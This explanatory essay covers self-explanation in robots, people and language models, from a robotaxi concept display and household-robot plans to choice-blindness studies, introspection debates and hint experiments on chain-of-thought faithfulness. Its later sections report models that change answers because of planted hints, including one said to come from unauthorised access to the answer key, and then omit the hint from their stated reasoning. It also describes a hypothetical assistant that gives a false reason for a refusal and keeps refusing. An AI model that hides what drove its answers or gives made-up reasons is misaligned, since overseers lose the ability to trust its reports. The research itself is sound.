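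The display showed part of the mechanism but did not identify the trigger. Something at that spot was still raising the number for a stopped vehicle, and finding it would take the same patient work as finding the metal strip at the office doorway. "Past training data" barely narrows down the origin, because the system learned everything from data.

Knowing part of the mechanism was still useful. An operator who blames the cone will expect trouble at every cone, and none at this spot once somebody removes the cone. Both expectations could be dangerous. According to Tomov, the explanation helped the researchers understand, predict and eventually eliminate the odd stops.

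### The cyclist

In the most interesting case, the car consistently stopped as it approached a cyclist, and the safety driver took this to mean that the planner had accounted for the cyclist. But the driver then noticed that the number for the cyclist concept was low, and became more cautious. Later analysis showed that the planner had been choosing trajectories that would have led to a collision, and that a backup braking system had overridden them each time.

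The published accounts disagree about what went wrong. MIT News says that the model was not properly configured to detect the cyclist, while Tomov says that the car was detecting the cyclist properly. According to The Rundown, whose account reconciles the two, the car's perception software had detected the cyclist, but the experimental planner was not set up to use information about cyclists.

Nobody would have learned this from the car's movements. A test that only counted collisions would have passed the planner, and the fault might not have been discovered until the backup brake was slow or badly adjusted. This is a good argument for having some access to a system's reasons even when its behaviour looks fine.

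The case also shows that the car can brake without a concept triggering it, although Tomov writes of CW-Net, "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it". The display covers only the planner, and other parts of the car can also stop it. Here the backup system stopped the car, as it was designed to do, but the display could not have shown the driver this. It showed a low number, which could have meant that the planner was ignoring the cyclist or that the concept layer had made an error. The driver sensibly prepared for the worse possibility, and it took a separate investigation to establish the cause.

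### What the studies with drivers and volunteers measured

The cone and cyclist demonstrations involve few people and few situations. To test whether the concepts help people in general, the team ran online studies in which participants predicted what the car would do. The Rundown reports that one study had nine experts from Motional and 30 people without expertise. Another compared the concept display with a display of speed and steering information, using data from 99 participants who had passed attention checks. Participants predicted the car's behaviour better with the concepts, and in the study of 99 this held for surprising events too. MIT News describes the improvement as significant.

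The team sensibly compared the concepts with speed and steering, because almost any extra display might make people watch the car more closely. But a prediction study measures only how useful the concepts are, and the argument that they are faithful depends on how the team built the planner.

The test conditions also limit the findings. According to MIT News, the robotaxi tests took place on a private track. The study of 99 people used recordings from public roads, made while a person was driving the car. The planner was an earlier experimental version with what Tomov calls "notable gaps", which made its mistakes easy to find. It is unknown whether the display prevents crashes, or how much it would help with a better planner, whose mistakes would be rarer and probably stranger. According to The Rundown, the team calls CW-Net a proof of concept, tried with one type of planner in a limited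 set of scenarios. They add that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities, and that a display in a production car must not distract.

The list of concepts also limits the explanations, and a longer track test would not fix this. Researchers chose the names before the car set off. If sunlight on wet asphalt makes the planner brake and no concept stands for glare, the explanation has to use another name, perhaps that of a stopped vehicle. It would then correctly identify which number changed but mislead the driver about why.

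### Robots that act on written plans

Household robots can avoid part of this difficulty if their makers write the plans by hand. A *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) robot keeps explicit records of what it takes to be true (its beliefs), what it is supposed to achieve (its desires or goals) and which plans it has committed to (its intentions). A belief in this sense is just a stored statement such as "dishwasher door: closed".

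*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) sets out when such a robot should explain itself and what the explanation should include. In the main example, a user asks the robot to load the used cups from the kitchen table into the dishwasher. The robot is closer to the table, so the user expects it to collect the cups, but it drives to the dishwasher instead.

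Each plan in the robot's library, written $\pi = (\tau, \gamma, \beta)$, has a triggering event $\tau$, a context condition $\gamma$ and a body $\beta$ that lists the steps. If an event matches $\tau$ and the robot's beliefs satisfy $\gamma$, the robot adopts the plan. A step can itself be a smaller plan. For example, the plan for storing a used cup contains a smaller one for opening the dishwasher if needed.

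To detect surprising actions, the program keeps a set $\mathcal{N}(a)$ of the actions a user would expect to follow each action $a$. If the next action is not in the set, the robot explains it and adds it to the set. A robot that starts with empty sets therefore explains each pair of consecutive actions only the first time it occurs. The robot's makers can fill in obvious pairs beforehand, such as opening a door and going through it. They can also keep separate sets for different users, since someone who did not hear the order to clean the kitchen may wonder why the robot is going there.

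To build the explanation, the program gathers the context conditions of the current plan and of the larger plans it belongs to. It then goes through the remaining steps until it reaches one that changes any of those conditions, and reports the conditions along with the steps up to that point. For the dishwasher, the condition is that the door is closed, and opening the door is the step that changes it. In plain English, the robot's answer would be, "The dishwasher is closed, so I am going there to open it."

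The simple rule for detecting surprise does not account for distances. Driving to the dishwasher was odd because the robot stood nearer to the table, but $\mathcal{N}(a)$ contains only pairs of actions. Once the robot has explained a pair of actions, it treats that pair as expected, even in later situations where it makes no sense to anyone watching. Wang and colleagues have so far built the system as a software prototype and leave tests on a physical robot to future work.

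### What people want a robot to tell them

The design drew on a survey of 33 people at several academic institutions. They read descriptions of kitchen chores in which a robot did something unexpected, rated their surprise from 1 to 5, and said whether they wanted an explanation. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9 to 5.6. Wang and colleagues overstate this result when they say people were more than three times as likely to want an explanation. If the ratings entered their model as 1 to 5, the fitted probability is about 42% at a rating of 1, 71% at 2 and 89% at 3. The analysis also counts 120 answers as the sample, although they came from 33 people, so the interval is probably too narrow. The direction of the effect is still believable, and it fits earlier research that Wang and colleagues cite, in which people expected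 explanations after errors or unexpected behaviour but not after routine success.

The participants also rated six types of explanation for usefulness, again from 1 to 5. Explanations that named the key circumstance, such as the closed door, scored 4.38. Adding an unnecessary further action lowered the score to 4.06. Long lists of the robot's beliefs scored 3.88, and long lists of its intentions scored 3.34. Explanations that gave only the action scored 1.53, and those that gave only the overall goal scored 1.59.

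The low score for goals seems to conflict with an older finding. The survey *Towards A Robot Explanation System* (Han, Norton et al., 2019) cites a study by Kaptein and colleagues in which adults clearly preferred explanations by goals to explanations by beliefs. The most likely reason for the difference is that the user in the kitchen had set the goal. "I am loading the dishwasher" tells that user nothing new, though it could be just what a visitor needs to know.

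People also have firm expectations about how robots will explain their actions. For *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Kopecka and Such (2025) showed 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three robots, ranging from a Toyota machine with a single gripper arm to the very lifelike Nadine. Each participant wrote the explanations they would expect for ten household actions, 1,800 in all. For all three robots, most explanations referred to perceiving, wanting or thinking, and more so for the more human-looking robots. Feelings and choices between alternatives rarely came up. Kopecka and Such counted generously, classing "The fridge was empty" as perception and "To keep the plant healthy" as desire, though neither mentions a mental state. Still, the participants wrote these explanations without knowing anything about how the robots worked.

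So an explanation in terms of beliefs and goals will sound right coming from almost any household robot, including one that has no stored beliefs or goals. Some researchers have used this deliberately. Han and Norton describe work by Ehsan and colleagues, who distinguish an explanation, which exposes a system's inner workings, from a *rationale*, which justifies an action the way a bystander without technical knowledge might. A rationale is designed to be plausible and can reassure a puzzled user, but it isn't meant to reveal the underlying algorithm.

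The BDI robot's answer about the dishwasher could match a rationale word for word. The difference is that the program took its answer from the stored belief and the plan that sent the robot across the kitchen. The survey's usefulness ratings could not have shown that difference.

### Answering "why not?"

The user in the kitchen may really want to know why the robot did not go to the table. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) addresses questions of the form "Why A and not B?" for robots that run on a *behaviour tree*, a branching diagram of checks and actions that the robot's software repeatedly runs through from the top. A *sequence* node runs its branches from left to right and succeeds only if they all succeed. A *fallback* node tries its branches in turn and fails only if they all fail. To have a robot open a dishwasher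 only when necessary, a programmer could write a fallback with the check "door open?" followed by the action "open door".

Earlier programs for explaining such trees could answer "Why are you doing this?" by naming a branch higher up, but they could not explain why the robot did not take a different action. Love and colleagues therefore turn the tree into a causal model, a network of variables in which each one depends on those that point to it. They add what the developers know about the robot's surroundings and its individual actions. To answer a question, the program searches for changes that would have led to B. It tests a change by setting a variable to a different value, cutting the links that would normally determine it, and recalculating every variable that depends on it.

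In their example, a robot shows a person a series of symbols to repeat from memory. The person gets it wrong and the robot ends the task. A caregiver asks why the robot did not show the series again. The program answers that the user's frustration level was 0.8, and that at 0.7 or lower the robot would have repeated the series. The robot also stores snapshots of the tree and its surroundings, so people can ask about earlier decisions.

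This is a counterfactual test run on a model of the controller. A behaviour tree consists of rules, so a program can work out what the robot would have done without running the robot again. The results depend on the added knowledge about the surroundings being correct. In simulated tests, Love and colleagues found their method's answers correct and fast enough for real-time use, and the method was more accurate and faster than a language model. Other researchers have given a language model the tree and its current state and let it write the answer. The model can handle almost any question, but its answer isn't guaranteed to match what the tree did.

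### What a plan leaves out

The reasons these robots give are faithful by construction, as long as the explaining program reads the right records. The program takes the cause from those records, so it doesn't have to be inferred from the outside. The stored belief that the door was closed satisfied the plan's condition, and the same belief appears in the explanation. The frustration level of 0.8 is the number that the tree compared with its limit.

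But these explanations are faithful only to the plan. Suppose a neural network estimates the user's frustration from a camera image and mistakes a squint for annoyance. "The frustration level was 0.8" would still be a faithful account of why the tree ended the task, but it would be wrong about the person, and the tree holds no information about how the network arrived at 0.8. Similarly, a reflection on the dishwasher's steel door could mislead the BDI robot's vision system, so that the robot drives over to open a dishwasher that is already wide open. It would then be in much the same position as the car with its phantom vehicle.

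Learned movement raises a similar problem. Han and Norton give the example of a robot that fails to pick up an object. An expert should be told that "No valid inverse kinematics solution was found", meaning that the software could find no set of joint angles that would put the hand where it had to go, while a bystander should be told that the robot could not reach the object. Both explanations are accurate, and the robot can give them because a conventional motion planner reports which step failed. A network that turns camera images directly into arm movements may close the gripper two centimetres to the left of the cup without any failed step to report.

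This gap would affect the doorway robot even if its makers gave it an explicit plan, such as "go to room 214, deliver parcel, return". The ten-second stop happens partway through "go to room 214" and is not a step in the plan. A program that compares each action with the expected next one would not detect anything unusual, so it would not offer an explanation. If an employee asked, the robot could truthfully answer that it was on its way to room 214.

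Written plans are therefore most informative about the designed part of a robot's behaviour, but the surprises that puzzle engineers longest tend to come from the learned parts. Splitting those parts into smaller steps with readable intermediate results would help. The car's concept layer does something similar by making one point in a learned computation readable, though the computation before that point remains opaque.

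### Whether the car explains itself

CW-Net probably doesn't let a car talk back, although Tomov introduces it by asking, "But what if your car could talk back?" Nobody asks the car a question, and it doesn't say why it stopped. It displays a set of numbers under headings that engineers chose, whether or not anything odd is happening. In the case of the cyclist, the driver concluded from the low number and the stop that something was wrong, which is how people use an instrument such as an oil pressure gauge.

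Unlike an oil gauge, which does not affect how the engine runs, CW-Net's concept numbers help to steer the car, so they are better evidence about the planner than a gauge-like add-on would be. The behaviour-tree program comes closer to a self-explanation in the ordinary sense, because it gives a reason for a particular decision when asked. But it is a separate program that researchers wrote to read the controller's records, and it could run just as well on another computer with a copy of them.

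Someone who only wants to know why the car stopped has little reason to care whether the answer comes from the car or from a device fitted to it. They need to know whether the reported reason helped produce the action, and people can check this in these machines because the process that leads to the action was designed by people. That design also limits what the machines can report. The display could show the driver that the backup brake had overridden the planner only if an engineer had thought to connect the brake to the display before the car encountered the cyclist.

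## Whether a statement about oneself counts as an explanation: arguments and studies of people

Psychologists have been checking people's explanations of their own behaviour against its real causes since at least the 1970s, and the results cast doubt on the standard by which we ordinarily accept such explanations. By that standard, a shopper who says she bought one jam over another because it was less sweet has explained her choice, even though nobody can trace the neurons behind it. The results therefore weaken the argument that it is unfair to ask more of a machine than of a person.

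### Four identical pairs of stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes the best-known check of people's explanations of their own choices. Interviewers in a shop, claiming to run a consumer survey, asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. The four pairs were identical. People chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair, yet nobody gave position as a reason. When asked directly, virtually everyone denied that position had mattered.

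Several other studies of choices among similar items have found a preference for the middle of the row, according to *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*. The argument requires only that position affected the shoppers' choices and that they didn't report this effect, whichever position they preferred.

In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Learning the relevant pair doubled the average frequency of the expected answer, such as Tide for the detergent, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned the pairs when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

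About a third of the students agreed, when asked directly, that the word pairs had probably influenced them. To test whether they were really aware of this, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of students who reported an influence by the number each pair had actually influenced. They estimated the second number by comparison with students who had not learned the pair. Accurate reports would have given a result close to 100% for each word. The results ranged from 0 to 244%, so for some words many more students reported an influence than the estimated number influenced.

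Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their own behaviour by consulting a general theory about what causes what, and naming a cause that seems plausible. The best evidence comes from an experiment in which 152 students read a harrowing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, some of them with certain passages removed. Removing the passages made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact. Yet 86% of those who had read a description of a messy crib said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read the passages beforehand predicted almost exactly the same effects, so an outsider could have supplied what the readers reported about their own minds.

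Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged weaknesses in these studies. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so the results don't show how often people are wrong in general. (Their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.) Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. A factor that shifts a group's choices may not have decided any particular person's choice, since some shoppers would have picked the right-hand pair anyway.

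### Reasons for choices that people did not make

Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the nerve fibres that connect the two halves of the brain. Afterwards, a picture shown on one side of the visual field reaches only the opposite half, and in most patients only the left half can speak. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described one such patient in 1978. They showed a chicken's claw to the left half of his brain and a snowy scene to the right half, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken, and his left hand, which the right half controls, chose a shovel. When they asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

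The half of the patient's brain that answered had not seen the snow. It saw a hand pointing at a shovel and produced a sensible reason for it. The doorway robot would be in much the same position if its language model saw only the log entry. But the patient's brain had been surgically divided, and few people have had this operation, so the case can't show how often an intact brain explains an action without knowing its cause.

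Studies of *choice blindness* come closer to ordinary life. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, let people taste two jams or smell two teas and pick the one they preferred. The researchers then secretly switched the contents of the containers, asked people to sample their choice again, and had them explain why they had chosen it. People detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

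Johansson, Hall and colleagues ran an earlier experiment of the same kind, reported in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task* (2005). They showed people pairs of photographs, asked which face was more attractive, and sometimes handed them the photograph they had not chosen. Many didn't notice and readily explained the choice they had not made. The researchers found no difference in emotion, detail or confidence between these explanations and the ones people gave for their real choices. BPS Research Digest reports that they also interviewed participants afterwards to rule out that people had noticed the swap and kept quiet.

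If a taster chose a sweet jam but was given a bitter one and praises its bitterness, that bitterness can't be why she made her choice. Tasters who received the jam they had chosen may have given their real reasons, but a listener had no way to tell their explanations from those of tasters who received a different jam.

### When people do know why

In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied to the sceptics that the reliability of a report depends on what the researcher asks for and when. Someone who multiplies 36 by 24 in her head while thinking aloud might say "seven hundred and twenty, plus a hundred and forty-four". She is reporting intermediate results as she attends to them, and a researcher can check them against her errors and the time she takes. If a researcher instead asks people later about a cause they never attended to, as in the stocking study,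 they have nothing to retrieve and can only infer an answer.

Nisbett and Wilson had allowed for this. They wrote that their studies could not show that people would never be accurate, and that a proper test would involve interrupting a process while it was going on, or alerting people beforehand to pay attention to it. They thought they had shown that people can't reliably answer the ordinary question when asked seconds or minutes afterwards.

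More recent work suggests that people can do better than that with some everyday choices. Suppose that someone looks through a long list of flats, and that her liking for each one is roughly

$$V = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_k x_k$$

Here each $x_i$ is a feature of the flat, such as its rent or the length of the commute, and $w_i$ is the weight she gives that feature. Given enough of her choices, a statistician can estimate the weights, ask her how much each feature mattered to her, and compare. Adam Morris and colleagues (2023) found that people choosing between options with several features could report the weights behind their choices fairly accurately. This was an easier task than explaining the choice of stockings, because the features that mattered were easy to see and were sensible things to care about. For the same reason, accuracy alone doesn't show that she has special knowledge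 of herself. A stranger who knows what people generally want from a flat might also guess the weights fairly well, so her reports would need to be compared with the stranger's guesses.

A philosophical reply, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that sceptics have misread the stocking experiment by confusing a decision process with the causes of that process. For example, one of the shoppers may really have found the last pair softer because it came last, and chosen it because it felt softer. "It was the softest" would then be a true report of a step in her decision, although she was wrong about the stockings and did not know what had caused the feeling. Her answer would resemble the test car's display, which showed part of the mechanism behind the phantom-vehicle stops but not the trigger.

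This is a fair defence of the shopper's account of her own decision, but it is less useful to a shopkeeper who wants to know why the right-hand pair sells.

### Whether a language model has anything to report from

*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) argues that a language model's account of its own output is less connected to what happened than a shopper's account of a choice she made. When someone asks a model to explain an output, the software runs the model again, as it would for any other text. A real explanation of the process would have to draw on the training data, the weights or the activations that produced the first output. If the model can't access that information while it writes the explanation, the explanation can't reflect it. Sarkar thinks that asking for the answer and the explanation in the same prompt makes no difference.

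He calls such texts "exoplanations" because they stand outside the output they are supposed to explain. They could be correct, and he thinks they can be useful for prompting people to think critically, but the reader must judge them like any other text. His example of the danger is the New York lawyers who submitted a brief citing non-existent cases. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered yes.

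The argument's premise that the model cannot access the information is too strong as a general claim about current models. Most of them use an *attention mechanism*, which lets the computation for each new word draw on activations from earlier positions in the text. When a model writes "because", activations from the point where it produced its answer can therefore still affect the computation. But the model may not use them in a way that makes the explanation true, and copying human explanations from the training data would usually be easier. Sarkar therefore gives a good reason to distrust these explanations by default, but his title claims an impossibility that only experiments could establish.

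### A causal link or privileged access

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, agree with Sarkar about the typical case. They asked Google's model Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. It listed six steps, the last of which was reading the poem aloud several times and adjusting it until it felt right. Gemini could not have read anything aloud before answering. Comșa and Shanahan conclude that the model was imitating how human writers talk about their work.

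They don't think every report is like this. They call a report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state of the model and a causal process links that state to the report. Their example is *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word. A model can't look this setting up, but a high temperature makes its sentences stranger. If the model writes a sentence, notes that it is strange and concludes that the temperature is high, the setting has caused the report through the sentence.

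Their best argument for such a modest standard is a comparison with people. According to several theories of self-knowledge, including Nisbett and Wilson's, people understand themselves much as they understand others, by applying a theory of how minds work to what they see themselves do. If that counts as introspection in people, it should also count when a model draws conclusions from its own sentences.

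Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) reply with a counterexample in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. A researcher takes a sleeping man's temperature, then wakes him and shows him the reading. He says correctly that he has a fever. His temperature caused the reading and the reading caused his statement, so the statement passes Comșa and Shanahan's test. But nobody would say that he had introspected, because anyone in the room could have read the thermometer.

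What he lacks is *privileged access*, which in this debate means knowledge that a system has of itself and that an outside observer with the same behavioural data lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives hunger as the standard human example, since you know that you are hungry without having to watch yourself eat. Song and colleagues define the idea for machines by comparing reliability and cost. Roughly, a process $P$ that yields information about a system's internal states is introspective if

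$$R(P) > R(Q) \quad \text{for every } Q \text{ with } C(Q) \le C(P)$$

where $R$ is reliability, $C$ is the amount of computation required, and $Q$ stands for any process open to an outsider with no special knowledge of the situation. The system can make mistakes, as long as an outsider who does no more computation would make more of them.

They defend this standard on the practical ground that people want models to introspect in order to learn things about the models that outside evaluation would miss. If a model learns about itself only by reading its own output, its report is no more informative than one from another model that reads the same output. Song and colleagues tested for a difference using the temperature setting and found that the model that had written the text had no advantage.

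*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), by Jack Lindsey, also finds Comșa and Shanahan's definition too weak, because it allows a model to work out its state from its own output. Lindsey prefers to call a model's ability to say how it would respond to a question "self-modelling" or "self-knowledge", and to keep "introspection" for access to the model's current internal states.

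Under Song and colleagues' definition, whether a model's report counts as introspective depends on what other people can do. If researchers invent a tool that reads the same state from the model's activations more reliably and with little computation, the model's reports of that state stop being introspective, although nothing in the model has changed. This would be a strange way to classify a person's reports of hunger, but it is much less strange if the question is whether asking the model is worthwhile.

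The definition also shows that privileged access and explanation are different. Anyone with a copy of the household robot's records could explain its trip to the dishwasher as well as the robot does, so the robot has no privileged access. Its explanation is still faithful, and more useful to the person in the kitchen than a privileged insight into some other part of the software.

### Text that anyone could have read

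Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, puts the thermometer objection in a more philosophical form. A researcher might ask someone who has written a paragraph about elephants to judge from it whether she was anxious or confident when she wrote it. If the writing is muddled, she may say "anxious" and be right, but she would say the same about a muddled paragraph by somebody else. Zakharova thinks the model that estimates its temperature is doing the same thing. Its evidence is public text, which would equally support a judgement about another system.

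She connects this with an idea from the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker. I can be wrong about whether I am hungry, but it makes no sense for me to feel hunger and wonder whether it is mine or someone else's. Philosophers call this *immunity to error through misidentification*. A model judging a strange sentence lacks this immunity, because the sentence might have come from a different model.

Comșa and Shanahan had already noticed that a language model, if given another model's conversation, could continue it as though it had taken part. To limit this problem, they asked for the sentence and the judgement in a single response. This makes it more likely that the model is judging its own work, but the model still bases its judgement on the text. Someone could run a test similar to the jam experiment by replacing a model's answer in the transcript with the opposite answer, asking why it had said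 that, and seeing whether it defended the substitute as fluently as the original.

Zakharova also argues that language models lack a *persistent subject*, someone who has the mental state and is still there to report it. Each step of a conversation is a separate processing event, possibly on machines in different places, and only the text connects them. A novel can contain a character's detailed diary even though no one introspected. She objects that if monitoring and reporting one's own states were enough for introspection, a smart heating system that sends room temperatures to its owner's phone would introspect.

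These points matter if the question is whether a model knows itself as a person does, or whether its reports are evidence of consciousness, which is largely what Zakharova has in mind. Explaining why a robot stopped doesn't require a persistent subject. A maintenance engineer's note about last week's fault may be an excellent explanation even if the engineer has since left the company. The argument from public text is more damaging for explanations, but it applies only to reports that rest on public text, so it would not apply to a report that drew on activations.

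### Causes and reasons

The explanations discussed so far, from the shopper, the patient and the model, are all claims about what caused something. But people who ask "why?" often want a reason that justifies what was done. Suppose a manager asks an employee why she turned down a customer's request. "Because I'd slept badly" may be the true cause, but it would be a strange defence. If she answers "Because he couldn't prove the account was his", she is giving a reason, and claiming that she was right to refuse.

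A reason of this kind can be criticised in two ways. It may be a bad reason, because the customer had shown his passport. Or she may not mean it, which becomes clear when she gives the next customer access to an account without any proof. The manager learned from her statement what to expect of her, even if she refused the first time because she was tired. This is why explanations between people can work well without much insight into causes. Sarkar notes that they rarely mention low-level psychology or neurology, and usually satisfy the listener anyway.

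A system that fails to act on a reason it states can still stand by that reason, but only if what it says has some effect on what it does. People also fail to act on their reasons, and nobody concludes that they never had any. When a colleague points out the second customer, the employee is likely to be embarrassed and either change what she does or withdraw the reason, so what she says still affects what she does.

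The doorway robot with a separate language model fails for this reason. Its language model has no contact with the controller. It can generate the explanation that the robot stops in case someone is coming, but the controller will still stop the robot for whatever it was trained to stop for. If the company made the stated reason a rule in the controller, the same explanation could become a commitment.

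A language model that works as an agent, taking actions as well as writing text, is harder to classify. The same network produces the statement and the next action, and it usually still has the statement in its input when it acts, so the statement can influence the action. However, investigators have caught agents acting against a judgement they had just written down. The influence normally ends with the conversation, unless someone stores the statement or trains the model on it. Zakharova's missing subject does matter here, because a promise requires someone who can keep it.

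If a model gives the same reason in thousands of separate conversations and acts on it in nearly all of them, people may still be able to rely on that reason, much as they rely on a company's published policy without asking who made the promise. Establishing that consistency takes a record of the model's behaviour, which one well-phrased answer can't provide.

### Four tests

The arguments above use different standards, and a self-explanation can meet one while failing another. There are four things to check:

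1. Is it true? Someone has to establish the cause independently, as the engineers did with tape on the metal strip.
2. Does it depend on the state it reports? Researchers change that state and see whether the statement changes with it.
3. Does it beat an outside observer? A person or another model sees the same behaviour and offers an explanation, and researchers compare the two for accuracy.
4. Does it help predict what the system does next? People who have heard the explanation forecast the system's behaviour, and so do people who haven't.

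The first two tests correspond to criteria that Lindsey calls accuracy and grounding. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) applies both, along with two others. One of these, internality, requires the causal link to stay inside the model, which rules out inference from its earlier output. Internality concerns how the model produces its report, whereas the third test here concerns the result, so a model could satisfy internality and still do no better than a bystander. The other criterion requires the report to come from a representation of the state itself, rather than from a direct translation of the state into words. Lindsey doesn't include prediction, which is reasonable because he is studying introspection, and a report of a passing state need not predict anything.

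The doorway robot shows that an answer can pass some of the tests and fail others. Suppose its language model has learned from maintenance manuals that robots have trouble with bright light, and it outputs "glare" whenever anyone asks about an odd stop. The answer is true at this doorway, and it helps people predict that the robot will stop there on the next sunny morning. But the model would have given the same answer if a loose wire had stopped the robot, so the answer doesn't depend on the cause. An employee who had read the manuals would also have done just as well. Nisbett and Wilson believed that people's correct explanations were generally of this kind.

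Now suppose the language model can read the controller's activations, and it says "there is a person in the doorway" whenever the activations for human legs are high. The doorway is empty, so the statement is false, but the model stops making it if engineers suppress those activations. The statement therefore carries information about the inside of the controller that no bystander has, and an engineer who knows how to interpret it will learn more from it than from the true statement about glare.

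A third version of the robot reports the serial number of the unit in its network that was most active when it stopped. The report is true, it changes when the activity changes, and nobody could have guessed it from watching the robot. But hearing "unit 40,112" does not help an employee predict where the robot will stop next.

A false explanation can also lead to correct predictions. Imagine an office assistant, built on a language model, that refuses to summarise a document because of a quirk in the file's formatting. Asked why, it says that the document contains medical records. This isn't why it refused, though anyone who had glanced at the document might have suggested the same reason. But the statement stays in the conversation and leads the assistant to refuse every later request involving medical material. A colleague who believed the explanation would predict these refusals correctly,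 and would have no reason to check the formatting until the assistant refused a non-medical document with the same quirk.

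## Experiments that plant a cause and check whether the model reports it

Nisbett and Wilson could check the shoppers' explanations because they had laid out the stockings themselves. Researchers test language models in a similar way. They add a *cue* to the prompt, such as a suggested answer, check that the model answers differently without it, and then see whether the model's explanation mentions the cue.

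### How the hint experiments work

In a small example from *CRoS* (2026), seven models trained by different methods all correctly answered 1 to a problem about a number sequence. When the prompt included a hint that the answer was 0, all seven switched to 0. Two acknowledged the hint, but most justified 0 without mentioning it.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this kind of test on a large scale. Each model answered a multiple-choice question once on its own and once with a hint that pointed to a wrong option, say C. If the answer changed to C, Young counted the hint as influential, and another language model judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged it. This gives an acknowledgement rate:

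$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{influenced answers whose explanation acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all influenced answers}}$$

Questions on which the model ignored the hint don't count either way.

Running a question once with the hint and once without gives only weak evidence that the hint caused a particular answer. A model that sometimes answers A and sometimes C might switch when any extra sentence is added to the prompt, in which case the content of the hint was not the cause. Running the question several times without the hint, or once with an irrelevant sentence instead, would show how often the answer changes without the hint.

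Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young, they used two kinds of cue, answers attributed to an authority and patterns in the position of the right answer. The positional cue is much like the row of stockings. Both kinds systematically shifted the models' answers, but the models did not mention the cues in their chains of thought.

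### What reasoning models acknowledged

Developers later trained *reasoning models*, largely by rewarding good results, to write a long chain of thought before answering. Since these models do much of their work in the text, it was reasonable to hope that the text would mention whatever had influenced them.

Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two such models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a lack of space probably doesn't explain the omission.

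Young repeated the test in 2026 on 12 models whose weights are publicly available, and collected 10,276 answers that hints had changed. Acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no strong relationship to the size of the model. It also depended on the kind of hint and on the method of judging:

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords plus a panel |
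|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag on the question gives this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| This answer came from unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

One method asked Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other counted any text containing telltale words as an acknowledgement and sent the rest to a panel of three models. For the professor hint, the two methods' acknowledgement rates differ by 43 percentage points. Many chains of thought probably mention the professor and then argue for the answer on other grounds. Whether that counts as reporting the cause depends on the definition, so readers need to know which definition the judge applied to interpret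 an acknowledgement rate.

This also makes it hard to see a trend over time. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost double the earlier figure. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient, and the model may have changed.

Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers that gave DeepSeek-R1 hints on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time, so a single overall rate would not describe either case.

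Users often see only the final answer, where acknowledgement rates are much lower. Using a rough keyword count, Young found acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the rate was 93% in the chains of thought and zero in the final answers. A companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), found acknowledgement only in the chain of thought in 55.4% of cases. Young infers that models suppress the acknowledgement, but the evidence doesn't establish this, because the prompt asked the models to select an option and did not ask what had influenced them.

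### Asking the model what it relied on

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) asked models to end each answer with a line naming the supplied information that the answer depended on, or "none". They also used a better test of influence. Each model answered a question once with a user's suggestion and then four times without it. The suggestion counted as influential if the first answer matched it and at most one of the other four did. It counted as non-influential if the model had not followed it, or if at least three of the four answers given without it matched it anyway. They left out the cases in between.

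A model can now fail to credit a suggestion that changed its answer, or credit one that made no difference. *Balanced accuracy* averages its success rates on suggestions that changed the answer and suggestions that didn't, so a model that always credits the suggestion, never does, or decides at random scores 0.50.

None of the eleven frontier models scored above 0.66. Nine of them credited only 1% to 31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini credited 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. It was therefore right about only 35% of those, and its score was (0.71 + 0.35) / 2 = 0.53. GPT-5.5 credited 55% of the influential suggestions and 23% of the others, for a score of 0.66.

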